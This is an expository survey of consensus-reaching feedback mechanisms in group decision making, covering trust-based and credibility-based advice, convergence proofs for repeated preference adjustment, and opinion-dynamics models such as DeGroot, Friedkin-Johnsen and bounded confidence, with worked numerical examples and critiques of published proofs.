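
Some recent models direct a member toward particular people. In *Twofold Personalized Feedback Mechanism for Social Network Consensus*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, members indicate whom they trust, and the program infers indirect trust between members who have no direct link. It then draws each member's advice from trusted peers, on the principle that people accept a recommendation more readily the more they trust its source. It also tailors the size of the suggested change to each member.

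If member 1 trusts member 3, the advice on A against C uses member 3's 0.02 in place of the collective value. With the same retention rate, the recommended value is 0.80 instead of 0.87. The change is larger because the collective value includes member 1's own 0.99, with a weight of 0.375, while member 3's value doesn't. Member 1 may be more willing to take advice from a trusted member, but may also resist making a larger change.

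These models assume that trust makes advice acceptable, which is plausible, but they don't test it. Wang and Chiclana (2024), in *Interactive dynamic trust network for consensus reaching*, observed that researchers had not yet measured the overall effect of trust relationships on reaching consensus. The effect of trust also depends on who trusts whom. A member who trusts only people with similar preferences is advised to change very little.

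### Asking less of credible members

Some members of a group often know more about the question than others, and a moderator may not want to press them as hard. *An Adaptive Feedback Mechanism for Consensus Reaching Processes Based on Individuals’ Credibility* (Cabrerizo, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to identify these members without having the moderator pick them. Each member writes a short argument about each option. Members then read one another's arguments and rate everyone else's credibility from 0 to 1, and each member's credibility is the average of the ratings they receive. The program sorts members into very credible, credible and hardly credible, and searches for disagreement most broadly among the hardly credible.

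In one example, four people rank a school's cafeteria, library, website and sports court for investment. The members' credibility values are 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.40. In the first round, the program sends the most credible member two change requests, the next member five, and the other two eight each. The consensus degree rises from 0.68 to 0.73 and then to 0.78, above the 0.75 threshold.

Cabrerizo and colleagues then repeated the example using the search and advice steps of an older mechanism that treats all members alike. They also ranked the services without any discussion.

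| Procedure | Final ranking | Consensus degree |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | Library, website, cafeteria, sports court | 0.68 |
| Same advice rules for everybody | Library, website, sports court, cafeteria | 0.79 |
| Less advice for credible members | Cafeteria, library, website, sports court | 0.78 |

The choice of feedback rule determined the winner in this example, moving the cafeteria from last place to first with nearly the same final consensus degree. The services started very close together, with average collective values between 0.49 and 0.52, so fairly small changes could reorder them.

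Cabrerizo and colleagues consider the last ranking the right one because the most credible member, who they think should lead the discussion, preferred the cafeteria. They say that when all members were treated equally, the two least credible members led because their similar evaluations added up. But the mechanism was designed to let credible members lead, so their leading is not evidence that the group chose well. The model also uses credibility twice, to set each member's weight in the collective preference and the number of changes the program recommends.

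The ratings may not reflect how much members know. The philosophers Carlo Martini, Jan Sprenger and Mark Colyvan review the case for adjusting to others' opinions in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (2013). They report that, in research on expert judgment, people's perceived expertise mostly has no positive correlation with their performance. The invented school example illustrates the risk. The member with the highest credibility strongly favors spending on the cafeteria and argues that the food is good, which is a poor reason to spend money on improving it.

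### Showing the effect before the member decides

A program can also show members what following its advice would do. *Visual consensus feedback mechanism for group decision making* (Chiclana, Wu and Herrera-Viedma, 2014) describes a picture that shows each member their position in the group and the options and judgments on which they differ from the others. *Trust based consensus model for social network* (Wu, Chiclana and Herrera-Viedma, 2015) adds a simulation of consensus levels before and after members follow the recommendations.

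Showing members the consensus levels makes it easier for them to refuse advice for a good reason, but it leaves out the effect on the decision, which they may care about most. Member 1 would see that lowering 0.99 to 0.87 raises agreement on A against C from 0.55 to 0.60. Member 1 would probably also want to know that the change lowers the group's preference for A from 0.386 to 0.341, making the group less likely to choose A, member 1's favorite. A program that already calculates the new consensus degree can show the new collective preference with no extra computation.

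### Advice without reasons

If member 1 asks why the preference for A over C should be 0.87, the program can only answer that the others prefer C. This answer gives no information about A or C themselves, so it isn't obvious that it should change anybody's mind.

*Rational Consensual Procedure*, a defense of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, makes this objection to weighted averaging in general. Habermas held that people should reach consensus through argument. The paper claims that if averaging replaces part of the argument, the group fails to use all its information and the participants have no commitment to the average. If averaging starts only after the argument has stopped, the group could just as rationally leave the question open until it knows more.

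This criticism is aimed at the theory that the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner set out in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981). In it, each member divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, including themselves, according to how much they respect each person's judgment. Everyone then replaces their own opinion with an average of all the members' opinions, using the weights they assigned, and repeats this until the opinions agree.

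The advice to member 1 is a step of this kind. Moving from 0.99 to 0.87 is equivalent to member 1 assigning weights of 0.875 to themselves, 0.05 to member 2 and 0.075 to member 3. Whether it is rational for member 1 to accept the advice therefore depends on whether they have reason to give the other two a combined weight of 0.125.

Lehrer argues that members who refuse to average at all are giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. Martini and colleagues answer that this follows only for people who already accept the model. They see a tension in holding an opinion while trusting someone who rejects it, but they say a person can resolve it by trusting the other less, and that averaging is only one of several ways to take an opinion into account. They also see little reason to repeat the procedure on questions of fact, because after one round the members have already used what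 they know about one another's opinions, and the others' later changes of opinion are not new evidence.

They find the procedure much easier to defend for preferences, because a weight can express how much a member cares about what someone else wants, and the average cannot be factually wrong. Further rounds can also bring new information. If you and a friend are choosing a restaurant and she keeps insisting on Thai food, you learn that her preference is stronger than yours, which is a reason to give way a little more.

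This argument applies to the students choosing a city for their trip. A student who wants the others to enjoy the trip has a reason to score Athens higher after learning how much they want to go there. The argument applies less well to the wine experts, because some know more about wine than others, and some of their disagreement may be about quality rather than taste.

Even for preferences, the argument supports only weights that members choose for themselves. Most feedback models apply one set of weights to everyone, and the designer or moderator chooses the retention rate. Member 1 may care a great deal about member 2 and not at all about member 3, but the advice would still be 0.87.

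Designers of feedback models can reply that the advice only locates the disagreement, and that the reasons come from the discussion that follows. This fits Mata and colleagues' description of consensus rounds, in which experts "express, discuss, and modify their preferences". The reply is convincing for identification rules. Telling members 1 and 3 that they are 0.97 apart on A against C, the largest gap between any two members on any pair of alternatives, gives them a good place to start talking without pushing either of them.

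Direction rules specify who should give way as well as where members disagree. The worked examples also lack the discussion that the reply relies on. The wine experts simply make all 56 changes. The school's four members write arguments but use them only to rate one another, and the program never presents an argument about the cafeteria when members disagree about it.

A moderator who takes the reply seriously could keep the identification rules and drop the rest. The program would show the disputed pair and the members who are furthest apart on it, and ask those members for their reasons without suggesting a new value. However, this would not ensure progress, since members may end up further apart after hearing each other's reasons.

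## Why repeated adjustment converges, and when it does not

A moderator who asks members to change their preferences over repeated rounds needs to know whether they will agree before reaching the round limit. If every member follows the retention formula, a few lines of algebra are enough to find out. It is harder to determine if only one member moves at a time, if members take steps of a fixed size, or if the preferences are rankings or yes-or-no answers, which have no halfway points.

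### Everybody moves

As before, xᵢ is member i's score, wᵢ is that member's weight and c is the weighted mean. If everybody applies the retention formula in each round with the same rate b, the new scores are:

new xᵢ = b × xᵢ + (1 − b) × c

The weighted mean of the new scores is b × c + (1 − b) × c, which is c again, so the mean stays where it was. Subtracting c from both sides of the formula gives:

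new xᵢ − c = b × (xᵢ − c)

In each round, a member's new value is b times their old value plus (1 − b) times the group mean, c. Each member's distance to the mean therefore shrinks by the factor b. So does the gap between any two members, because both add the same amount, (1 − b) × c. After t rounds, every distance is bᵗ times its starting value. The same holds for each entry in a table of pairwise judgments.

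Here are the five members of the running example with a retention rate of 0.8.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Member 2 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Member 3 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Member 4 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Member 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Collective preference | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Average distance to it | 0.259 | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

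A consensus threshold of 0.85 allows an average distance of 0.15, which the group reaches in the third round. A moderator can calculate the number of rounds beforehand. If D is the starting distance, L is the limit and b is the retention rate, the group needs the smallest whole number t for which bᵗ × D is at most L, so t must be at least log(L/D) / log(b). Here the formula gives 2.44, so the group needs three rounds. It would need one round with a retention rate of 0.5, six with 0.9, and eleven with 0.95.

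The number of rounds also depends on the measure. All four distances from the section on measurement are multiplied by 0.8 in each round, but they start from different values.

| Measure | Distance at the start | Rounds to reach 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the collective preference | 0.259 | 3 |
| Average distance between pairs | 0.459 | 6 |
| Largest distance to the collective preference | 0.74 | 8 |
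| Largest gap between two members | 1 | 9 |

Scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so nine rounds at 0.8 are enough for any group, on any of these measures. This guarantee holds for every possible set of preferences, including random ones and those of people who detest each other's favorites, so reaching the threshold is no evidence about the group.

By the same proof, three rounds of automatic adjustment at 0.8 have exactly the same effect as one round at 0.512, which is 0.8 cubed. Rounds are useful if members talk and reconsider between them, but a program that makes all the changes could make them in one step. Automatic adjustment also never changes the collective preference, so the same option always wins. The three students would still average 0.6 for Athens and 0.53 for Belfast after a hundred rounds.

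The mean stays fixed only if all members have the same retention rate. If each member i keeps a share bᵢ, the members still converge, and each round multiplies the largest gap by at most the highest bᵢ, but they no longer converge on the weighted mean. Member i moves by (1 − bᵢ) × (c − xᵢ), so the sum of wᵢ × xᵢ / (1 − bᵢ) over all members stays constant, and the group converges on a mean in which each weight is divided by 1 − bᵢ. A member who takes steps half as large as everyone else's therefore counts double. If member 5 kept 0.9 while the others kept 0.8, the group would converge on 0.34 instead of 0.26. Models that tailor the size of the suggested change to each member, such as the trust model of Wu, Wang and colleagues, therefore also redistribute influence.

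### Only the furthest member moves

In many models, only the member furthest from the group is asked to change in each round. This means less work for the group, but the simple proof of convergence no longer applies, because each change moves the mean and so changes everyone else's distance from it.

Suppose four members with equal weights score an option 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it. The moderator picks one of the members at 1, who moves to 0.9. The mean falls to 0.475, so the other member at 1 is now 0.525 away. The largest distance from the mean has risen, even though the only member who changed their score moved toward the mean. We therefore cannot prove that the largest distance falls in every round.

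The weighted variance does fall in every round. It is the sum over all members of wᵢ × (xᵢ − c)², so it uses squared distances. Suppose member h, at a distance d from the mean, moves to a distance of b × d. If the mean stayed where it was, the variance would fall by:

w_h × (1 − b²) × d²

The mean moves, but this can only lower the variance further, because the weighted mean minimizes the sum of squared distances. In the example, the formula gives a fall of 0.25 × 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.0225, but the variance falls slightly more, from 0.25 to 0.2269.

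The variance is an average of squared distances, so the furthest member's squared distance is at least as large as the variance. Each round therefore removes at least a share w × (1 − b²) of the remaining variance, where w is the smallest weight in the group. With four equal weights and a retention rate of 0.8, each round removes at least 9%. The variance and all the distances therefore approach zero, so the process converges.

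The proof does not determine where the members meet. After the first move in the example, the other member at 1 is the furthest from the mean and has to move next. From then on, the two members who started at 1 make every move, because the higher of them is always further from the mean than the members at 0 are. After 23 moves, the average distance is below 0.15 and the collective preference has fallen from 0.5 to 0.14. If the moderator had broken the initial tie the other way, the collective preference would have ended at 0.86. When everybody moves in each round, the same group needs six rounds and 24 individual changes, and the collective preference stays at 0.5.

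In the running example, the furthest-member rule takes eleven rounds. Member 5 makes eight of the changes and falls from 1 to 0.33, member 4 makes two changes, and member 3 makes one. Members 1 and 2 never move. The collective preference falls from 0.26 to 0.16, so the rule pulls the group's position toward its two lowest scorers.

One change per round is also slow in large groups. In a group of a hundred with a limit of 30 rounds, at least 70 members will have changed nothing when the process stops.

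### What the published proofs cover

Researchers have proved convergence for many models, but what converges differs from proof to proof. Zeshui Xu published one of the first convergent algorithms for changing members' opinions in 2009. In *Distance-based consensus models for fuzzy and multiplicative preference relations*, Xu, Li and Wang (2013) examine a later algorithm by Xu and Cai, in which every member applies the retention formula to each pairwise judgment at the same rate. Xu and Cai meant to derive the members' weights by optimization, but Xu, Li and Wang prove that the optimization gives every member the same weight unless the members already agree completely. They count this as a defect because it makes the optimization pointless, although it also keeps the weights constant from round to round, so the simple proof above applies to this algorithm. They also object that Xu and Cai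 give no guidance on choosing the retention rate, and that the changes distort the members' original judgments.

In *Group decision making with q-rung orthopair hesitant fuzzy preference relations* (Wan and Zhang, 2022), members can give several possible values for and against each judgment. A number q limits how high the values for and against can be together. A member can't give 0.8 for and 0.5 against when q is 1, because the sum exceeds 1, but can when q is 2, because the sum of the squares is 0.89. Wan and Zhang prove that each member's distance to the group shrinks by the same constant factor in every round, using an argument similar to the one above.

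But the proof uses an ordinary weighted mean, whereas the model's collective preference is the q-th root of an average of q-th powers. The two are the same only when q is 1. Suppose two members with equal weights have values of 0 and 1 on one judgment, q is 2, and the retention rate is 0.8. Their distances to the collective value are 0.71 and 0.29. According to the theorem, these should become 0.57 and 0.23 after one round, but they become 0.53 and 0.27. The members still converge because each keeps 0.8 of their own value and adds the same share of the same collective value. The gap between them therefore shrinks to exactly 0.8 of its previous size each round, however the program calculates the collective value.

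Their algorithm also has a step that the theorem leaves out. If a member's new table is no longer consistent enough, the program repairs it before the next round, which may move the member further from the group. This could be one reason why Huang, Tang and Zhang (2023), in *An Automatic Consensus Reaching Approach With Preference Adjustment Willingness for Group Decision-Making*, say that existing automatic approaches cannot guarantee that they will reach their consistency and consensus thresholds.

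Models that adjust one member at a time often come with a proof about that member only. In *An Analytic Hierarchy Process Model of Group Consensus* (2014), Dong and Saaty work with ratio comparisons, and in each round the moderator suggests a change to the member whose table differs most from the group's. They measure the difference with an index that equals 1 when the two tables match, and they accept values up to 1.01. To show that their process works, they cite a 2012 proof by Wu and Xu that the adjusted member's index will fall. Wu and Xu's *A concise consensus support model for group decision making* (2012) uses a similar process for reciprocal preference relations, with the group's table as a reference for the experts' changes.

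A fall in the mover's index isn't enough to show that the group will agree. In the example with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mover's distance falls from 0.5 to 0.425, but the distance of the other member who scored 1 rises. The variance argument supplies the missing step. It also applies to Dong and Saaty's model, which combines ratios with a geometric mean, the equivalent of an ordinary mean of logarithms. Their formula for a change is the retention formula applied to logarithms, so the variance of the logarithms falls whenever someone accepts a suggestion. For example, if a member thinks one option is 9 times as good as another and the group's value is 1, a retention rate of 0.8 gives 9 to the power of 0.8, or 5.8.

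Dong and Saaty also prove that if all members start with acceptably consistent tables, their tables stay acceptably consistent. This is an advantage of changing the whole table at once, because advice on single pairs can introduce contradictions, as it did for member 1 in the previous section.

Ren and colleagues' program calculates the collective preference once and then repeatedly moves whichever member agrees with it least. Because this target stays fixed, unlike a moving mean, one member's change can't increase anybody else's distance from it. They give a full proof only for the part of the method that repairs contradictions, and say that the proof for consensus follows the same idea. They assume that the index falls by at least some fixed amount Δ in every round, so if the rounds never ended, it would eventually be negative, which is impossible.

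The assumption of a minimum fall can't hold for endless rounds. In the running example the falls are 0.052, 0.041 and 0.033, and they keep getting smaller. Ren and colleagues' tests on random tables stop when the index falls by 0.0001 or less, so the falls shrink there too. For the consensus part the argument is easy to repair, because the process only has to get below a limit. While a member's distance is above 0.15, a retention rate of 0.8 removes at least 0.03 from it each time that member moves, so each fall has a minimum size until the member reaches the limit.

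In *A geometrical method for consensus building in GDM*, Kou, Peng and colleagues (2021) underrate earlier convergence proofs by presenting their own as an improvement on a literature that relied on simulation. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between preferences, written as lists of numbers. The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional, so scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for two cities agree perfectly with scores of 0.3 and 0.2. Members who converge on this measure agree on how many times better one option is than another, but they can still differ on how good either option is.

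### Fixed steps toward a winner

In *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon, 2021), all members take steps of the same size, however far they are from the group. In each round, a voting rule picks a winner, which may be a point, a ranking or a set of candidates. Every member then moves exactly one step closer to the winner, or all the way if it is less than a step away. Members may choose any route that brings them a full step closer. The process counts as convergent only if it ends in complete agreement after a finite number of rounds, whatever the members' initial opinions and routes.

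The simplest case is a rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to the members. When the members each move one step toward this point, its total distance falls by one step for each member who moves. No other point's total can fall by more, because a member who moves one step gets at most one step closer to any point. The chosen point therefore still has the smallest total after every round, and the members all reach it in as many rounds as the furthest member needs steps.

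When members score a single option, this point is the median. In the running example, if the members have equal weights, it is 0.36, which is member 3's original score. With steps of 0.05, member 5 is the last to reach it, after 13 rounds. Ben Zvi and colleagues show that the median also works with several options if the distance between two members is either the sum of their differences or the straight-line distance.

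The mean is a harder case because it moves. Ben Zvi and colleagues argue that some members are always above it and some below, so their steps partly cancel out, the mean moves by less than a step, and the members catch up with it. This argument holds for straight-line distance but not always for the sum of absolute differences. Suppose one student scores Athens 0.1 and Belfast 0.9, another does the reverse, and the step is 0.1. The first raises Athens to 0.2 and the second raises Belfast to 0.2. Each is now a full step closer to the old mean of 0.5 for each city, but the mean has also moved a full step, to 0.55 for each.

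The members still converge, by the variance argument. No score crosses the mean, so each full step lowers the sum of squared distances from the mean by at least a fixed amount. Only a limited number of full steps can therefore occur before every member is within one step of the mean and joins it.

With three or more options, convergence can fail if the distance between two members is measured as their largest difference on any one option. Ben Zvi and colleagues give an example with three members, which is easier to follow with 4 added to every value. The scale has no upper limit and the step is 1.

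| Round | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Each member's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 6, 6 | 6, 0, 6 | 6, 6, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 7, 7 | 7, 1, 7 | 7, 7, 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 8, 8 | 8, 2, 8 | 8, 8, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 4 |

Each member is 4 below the mean on one option and 2 above it on the other two, and only the largest difference counts. If a member raises all three scores by 1, the largest difference from the old mean falls from 4 to 3. This is a valid step, even though two of the scores have moved away from the old mean. But when everyone does this, the mean also rises by 1 and everyone is 4 away again, so the scores rise forever. In a similar example with four members, the median also rises without end.

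The members could have avoided this by moving straight toward the mean, because the proof for the retention formula would then apply under any of these distances. On a scale from 0 to 1, this run would also end when the high scores reached 1. The example still shows that a feedback mechanism can record progress in every round while the group gets no closer, if it checks only a member's largest disagreement, and only against the old collective preference.

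For rankings, Ben Zvi and colleagues mainly measure distance by the number of swaps of neighboring options needed to turn one ranking into another. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the members' rankings, so the winner stays the same as members move toward it. In the three-member group from the earlier sections, member 1 ranks the options A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A. The winner is C, B, A, which is three swaps from member 1's ranking. With one swap per round, member 1 reaches it in three rounds, and the others change nothing.

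Ben Zvi and colleagues also prove convergence for plurality (which orders options by number of first places), Borda (by points for each position), Copeland (by pairwise wins) and the single transferable vote (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places). Under these rules the winner can change between rounds. The researchers define a score for the whole set of rankings and show that it always moves in the same direction until everybody agrees. There are only finitely many sets of rankings, so the process must end, but they give no upper limit on the number of rounds.

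### Yes-or-no judgments

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine members' answers when a group must agree on connected yes-or-no questions, such as which projects to fund within a budget. Slavkovik and Jamroga (2018), in *Iterative Judgment Aggregation*, propose a process with no moderator and no collective preference. Every member announces a set of answers. Then, all at the same time, each member moves to a neighboring set if doing so reduces the total distance to the other members. Two permitted sets are neighbors if there is no permitted compromise between them, and the distance between two sets is the smallest number of moves between neighbors needed to get from one to the other.

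This process can stop without agreement. Suppose three committee members each want to fund only their own project, A, B or C. They must fund at least one and can't afford all three. The permitted sets form a ring: A, AB, B, BC, C, AC and back to A. Each member is two moves from each of the others. If the member who wants A accepts AB, the distance to the member who wants B falls from two to one, but the distance to the member who wants C rises from two to three. The total is still four, so that member has no reason to move. Neither do the others, so the process ends where it began. Slavkovik and Jamroga prove that this happens whenever three members are equally far apart on a ring. If the committee could also fund nothing, all three would give up their own project in the first round and agree to fund none.

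An even number of members can also switch back and forth forever. If two of four members want A and the other two want AB, each is at distance zero from one member and distance one from the other two. By switching, each would expect to be at distance zero from two members and distance one from the third. So all four switch, which recreates the same split with the sides reversed. A moderator could prevent this by letting members move one at a time. Slavkovik and Jamroga instead suggest stopping when a position repeats and choosing one of the members' answers at random, although somebody then has to run the process.

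Some groups provably reach agreement. If members can move directly from any permitted set to any other, and one set has more supporters than every other, everybody adopts it in one round. If several sets tie for the most supporters, an odd number of members who choose at random between equally good moves will eventually agree, with probability 1. When members can move only between neighboring sets, the proof of agreement requires an odd number of members, at least five, and the sets between their positions must form either a tree (a network without rings) or a network in which no set has more than two neighbors.

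A group can converge on a result that none of its members wanted. Suppose two managers will hire a candidate only if the candidate is both qualified and affordable. One thinks the candidate is affordable but not qualified, and the other thinks the reverse, so both are against hiring. Each manager can reach two permitted compromises in one move: no to all three questions (qualified, affordable, hire) or yes to all three. If each manager chooses between these by tossing a coin, there is a one in four chance that both move to yes in the first round and hire someone neither wanted to hire. If members can change only one answer at a time, an answer that everybody agreed on at the start can't change. But some groups then can't move at all, because changing any one answer breaks the rule that connects the answers.

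### Every prescribed move

The proofs of agreement in this section all assume that the members, or a program acting for them, make the moves the rule prescribes. Ben Zvi and colleagues describe their version, in which everybody takes a full step every round, as very extreme. They point out that this makes the failures more significant, because even such cooperative members may not agree. For later work, they suggest studying members who take smaller steps and members who sometimes move away from the group.

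With a weighted mean, any move straight toward the mean that doesn't pass it lowers the variance, so members can skip rounds or go only part of the way, as long as someone keeps taking steps above some minimum size. The proof fails if members move away from the mean, because that raises the variance, and it gives no guarantee if some members stop moving altogether. For example, two people who keep their scores at 0 and 1 will stay one unit apart, whatever the rest of the group does.

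Researchers disagree about whether a program that adjusts experts' judgments is forcing them to change. Wan and Zhang say their algorithm has the advantage of not forcing experts to modify their judgments, since the program does this for them. Dong and Saaty think that earlier models with convergence proofs usually force members to change, and that a suggestion members can't refuse is a command. Huang and colleagues criticize automatic approaches for overlooking how willing members are to adjust. The algebra is the same in either case, but it describes what a group will do only if the members accept the changes.

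Dong and Saaty therefore give up the guarantee of agreement. Members in their model may reject a suggestion, and the moderator then turns to the most discordant member who hasn't yet refused. The process ends when everybody's index is acceptable, everybody has refused, or it reaches the limit on rounds.

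## Convergence when members listen only to some of the others

In most of the processes described so far, every member moves toward the same collective preference. But people on real committees trust some colleagues more than others. DeGroot's 1974 model allows for this and needs no moderator. Like Lehrer and Wagner's procedure, it repeatedly takes weighted averages of members' opinions, and members can give zero weight to anyone they don't trust.

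### Averaging over trusted members

Write wᵢⱼ for the weight that member i gives to member j's opinion. Each member's weights sum to 1 and stay the same in every round. The update is:

new xᵢ = wᵢ₁ × x₁ + wᵢ₂ × x₂ + … + wᵢₙ × xₙ

If W is the table of weights, with one row per member, and x(t) is the column of opinions after t rounds, each round is one matrix multiplication, x(t + 1) = W x(t). Therefore x(t) = Wᵗ x(0), where Wᵗ is the product of t copies of W.

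Take the three students who scored Athens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose students 1 and 3 both talk to student 2 but never to each other.

| | Weight on student 1 | Weight on student 2 | Weight on student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Student 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first round, student 1 moves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. The others follow the same rule.

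| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Student 2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Student 3 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

All three students converge on 0.65, although students 1 and 3 never communicate directly. The plain mean of the three initial scores is 0.6. The agreed value is higher because it is an average weighted by influence, and student 2 has the most influence.

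A member's influence is the sum, over everybody who listens to them, of the listener's own influence times the weight the listener gives them. The influences must sum to 1, and here they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. For student 2, for example, 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. The average weighted by these influences stays the same in every round, so it must also be the value the group agrees on: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.65.

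### How fast the group agrees

The speed of convergence depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvalue is a number by which W scales a pattern of opinions without changing its shape. A round leaves identical opinions unchanged, so 1 is always an eigenvalue. In the example, if student 1 is above the agreed value and student 3 is equally far below it, one round halves both distances, so 0.5 is also an eigenvalue. The remaining eigenvalue is 0, which corresponds to a pattern of disagreement that disappears in one round.

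After a few rounds, only the slowest kind of disagreement is left, and it shrinks by the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, in each round (its sign doesn't matter). The number of rounds it takes to halve the disagreement is:

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

With λ₂ = 0.5, disagreement halves every round, so the gap between students 1 and 3 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The retention formula in the previous section is the special case in which all members mix their own opinion with the same collective preference. The second eigenvalue is then the retention rate, so a rate of 0.8 halves disagreement about every three rounds.

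Suppose student 3 becomes harder to persuade and gives their own opinion a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Their influence rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the agreed value falls from 0.65 to 0.54. The group also takes longer to agree, because λ₂ rises to 0.65.

### When the weights rule out agreement

Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019) state in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* that the group will agree, whatever its starting opinions, if and only if there is a round after which at least one member's original opinion has some weight in everybody's current opinion. This condition is met if a chain of trust leads from every member to every other and at least one member gives some weight to their own opinion.

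Members who give no weight to their own opinions can cycle forever. If two people with scores of 0 and 1 each adopt the other's opinion completely, they swap scores in every round. The second eigenvalue of their weight matrix is −1, so the disagreement never shrinks.

The condition requires only one member whose opinion reaches everybody, and that member doesn't have to listen to anyone else. If student 3 gives a weight of 1 to their own opinion and the others keep their weights, all three still agree, at 0.1. The consensus degree is then perfect, so a moderator who looked only at that number couldn't tell that student 3 had ignored the others.

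A group can also be divided into parts that don't listen to each other. *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks* (Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2014) gives an example in which three members start with opinions of 10, 5 and −5. Member 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on their own opinion and 0.2 on member 2's, member 2 puts 0.4 on member 1's and 0.6 on their own, and member 3 trusts only themselves. Members 1 and 2 converge to about 8.33, and member 3 stays at −5.

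### Members who hold on to their first opinion

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model so that members keep giving some weight to their original opinions. In each round, a member's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the average of the opinions they listen to.

Suppose two members start at 0 and 1, and in each round both give half the weight to their starting value and half to the group mean, which is 0.5. The first moves to 0.25 and the second to 0.75. The mean is still 0.5, so every later round gives the same two values and the members stay 0.5 apart.

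If all members of a group give the same share s to their starting opinion and the rest to the weighted mean, every distance falls to s times its original size in the first round and then stays there. The five members of the running example start with an average distance of 0.259, so they can reach a threshold of 0.85 only if s is at most 0.58. If the group measures the largest gap instead, s must be at most 0.15. Extra rounds don't help such a group, which a moderator could detect by comparing the second round with the first.

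### Members who ignore distant opinions

In a bounded-confidence model, members listen only to people whose opinions are close to theirs. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and their colleagues, members meet in random pairs and move toward each other if their opinions are within a set distance, the confidence bound. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, everybody moves at the same time to the plain average of all opinions within their bound.

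The five members of the running example, who start at 0, 0.09, 0.36, 0.45 and 1, settle as follows under the Hegselmann-Krause rule.

| Confidence bound | Where the members settle |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Two at 0.045, two at 0.405, one at 1 |
| 0.3 | Four at 0.225, one at 1 |
| 0.6 | All at 0.356 |

If members listen only to those whose opinions are within 0.2 of their own, the group splits into three clusters after one round. Further discussion cannot join the clusters, because nobody is within 0.2 of anybody in another cluster. With a bound of 0.6, member 4 listens to member 5, which brings the two ends of the group together.

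Noorazar and colleagues report that, in simulations, groups switch from splitting to agreeing when the bound reaches about 0.27 in the paired version and 0.19 in the simultaneous one. These values don't carry over to a small committee. The five members stay split at 0.3 because nobody scored the option between 0.45 and 1. *A Continuous Opinion Dynamic Model in Co-evolving Networks* (Dong and Zhou, 2017) points out that research on such thresholds usually simulates thousands of members, while most decision groups are much smaller.

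Dong and Zhou turn bounded confidence into a decision procedure for groups of 10 to 100. The procedure removes any link between two members whose opinions are too far apart and adds one between two who nearly agree. Only the pairs in between negotiate. When no such pair is left, the process stops, even if the group is in several clusters, and the program combines the opinions into one judgment. Members therefore don't have to move toward views they find unacceptable. However, a member's weight is their number of links, so people gain weight by holding opinions close to those of others. With a confidence bound of 0.3, member 5 would have no links and so no weight.

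### Trust networks in decision models

Decision-support models use trust to set the members' weights, fill in missing judgments and direct feedback. *Consensus reaching in social network group decision making* (Dong, Zha and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work. Members typically rate their trust in one another from 0 to 1, and the program estimates missing ratings by following chains of trust. If you trust a colleague at 0.8 and the colleague trusts a third person at 0.5, some models multiply the values and give you a trust of 0.4 in the third person. Others take the smaller value, 0.5.

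The usual way to set weights is to average the trust each member receives from the others and then scale the averages to sum to 1. For the three students, using the weights in the table as trust ratings, this gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and a collective score for Athens of 0.70. If the students talked until they agreed, they would reach 0.65. The two values differ because the average leaves out how much each student trusts their own opinion. It also counts trust from someone nobody listens to as much as trust from the most influential member.

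When a member leaves a judgment blank, a program fills it in by averaging the judgments of the members they trust, or by copying the one from the most trusted. Dong and colleagues warn that the error will probably be large if a member's preferences differ from those of the people they trust. Copying also creates a problem for consensus models, because a copied judgment always counts as agreement. Suppose student 3 leaves Athens blank and trusts only student 2. The program enters 0.8 instead of the 0.1 that student 3 would have given, and the consensus degree on Athens is 0.96 instead of 0.67.

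When the advice points to a trusted member, one of the rules in the 2018 review also uses the trust rating to set how far to move. A member who rates another at 0.8 should move 80% of the way to that person's value. In the three-member group, member 1 preferred A to C at 0.99 and would have to move to 0.21 if they trusted member 3 that much. Trusting someone's judgment in general does not justify moving that far toward their value on every question.

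Some models combine trust and agreement. Gai, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Consensus-trust Driven Bidirectional Feedback Mechanism for Improving Consensus*, divide a large group into subgroups and sort each pair of subgroups into one of four categories, according to whether their agreement and their trust pass set thresholds. Each category gets a different kind of advice. This makes sense because two subgroups that disagree but trust each other probably need different advice from two that disagree without that trust.

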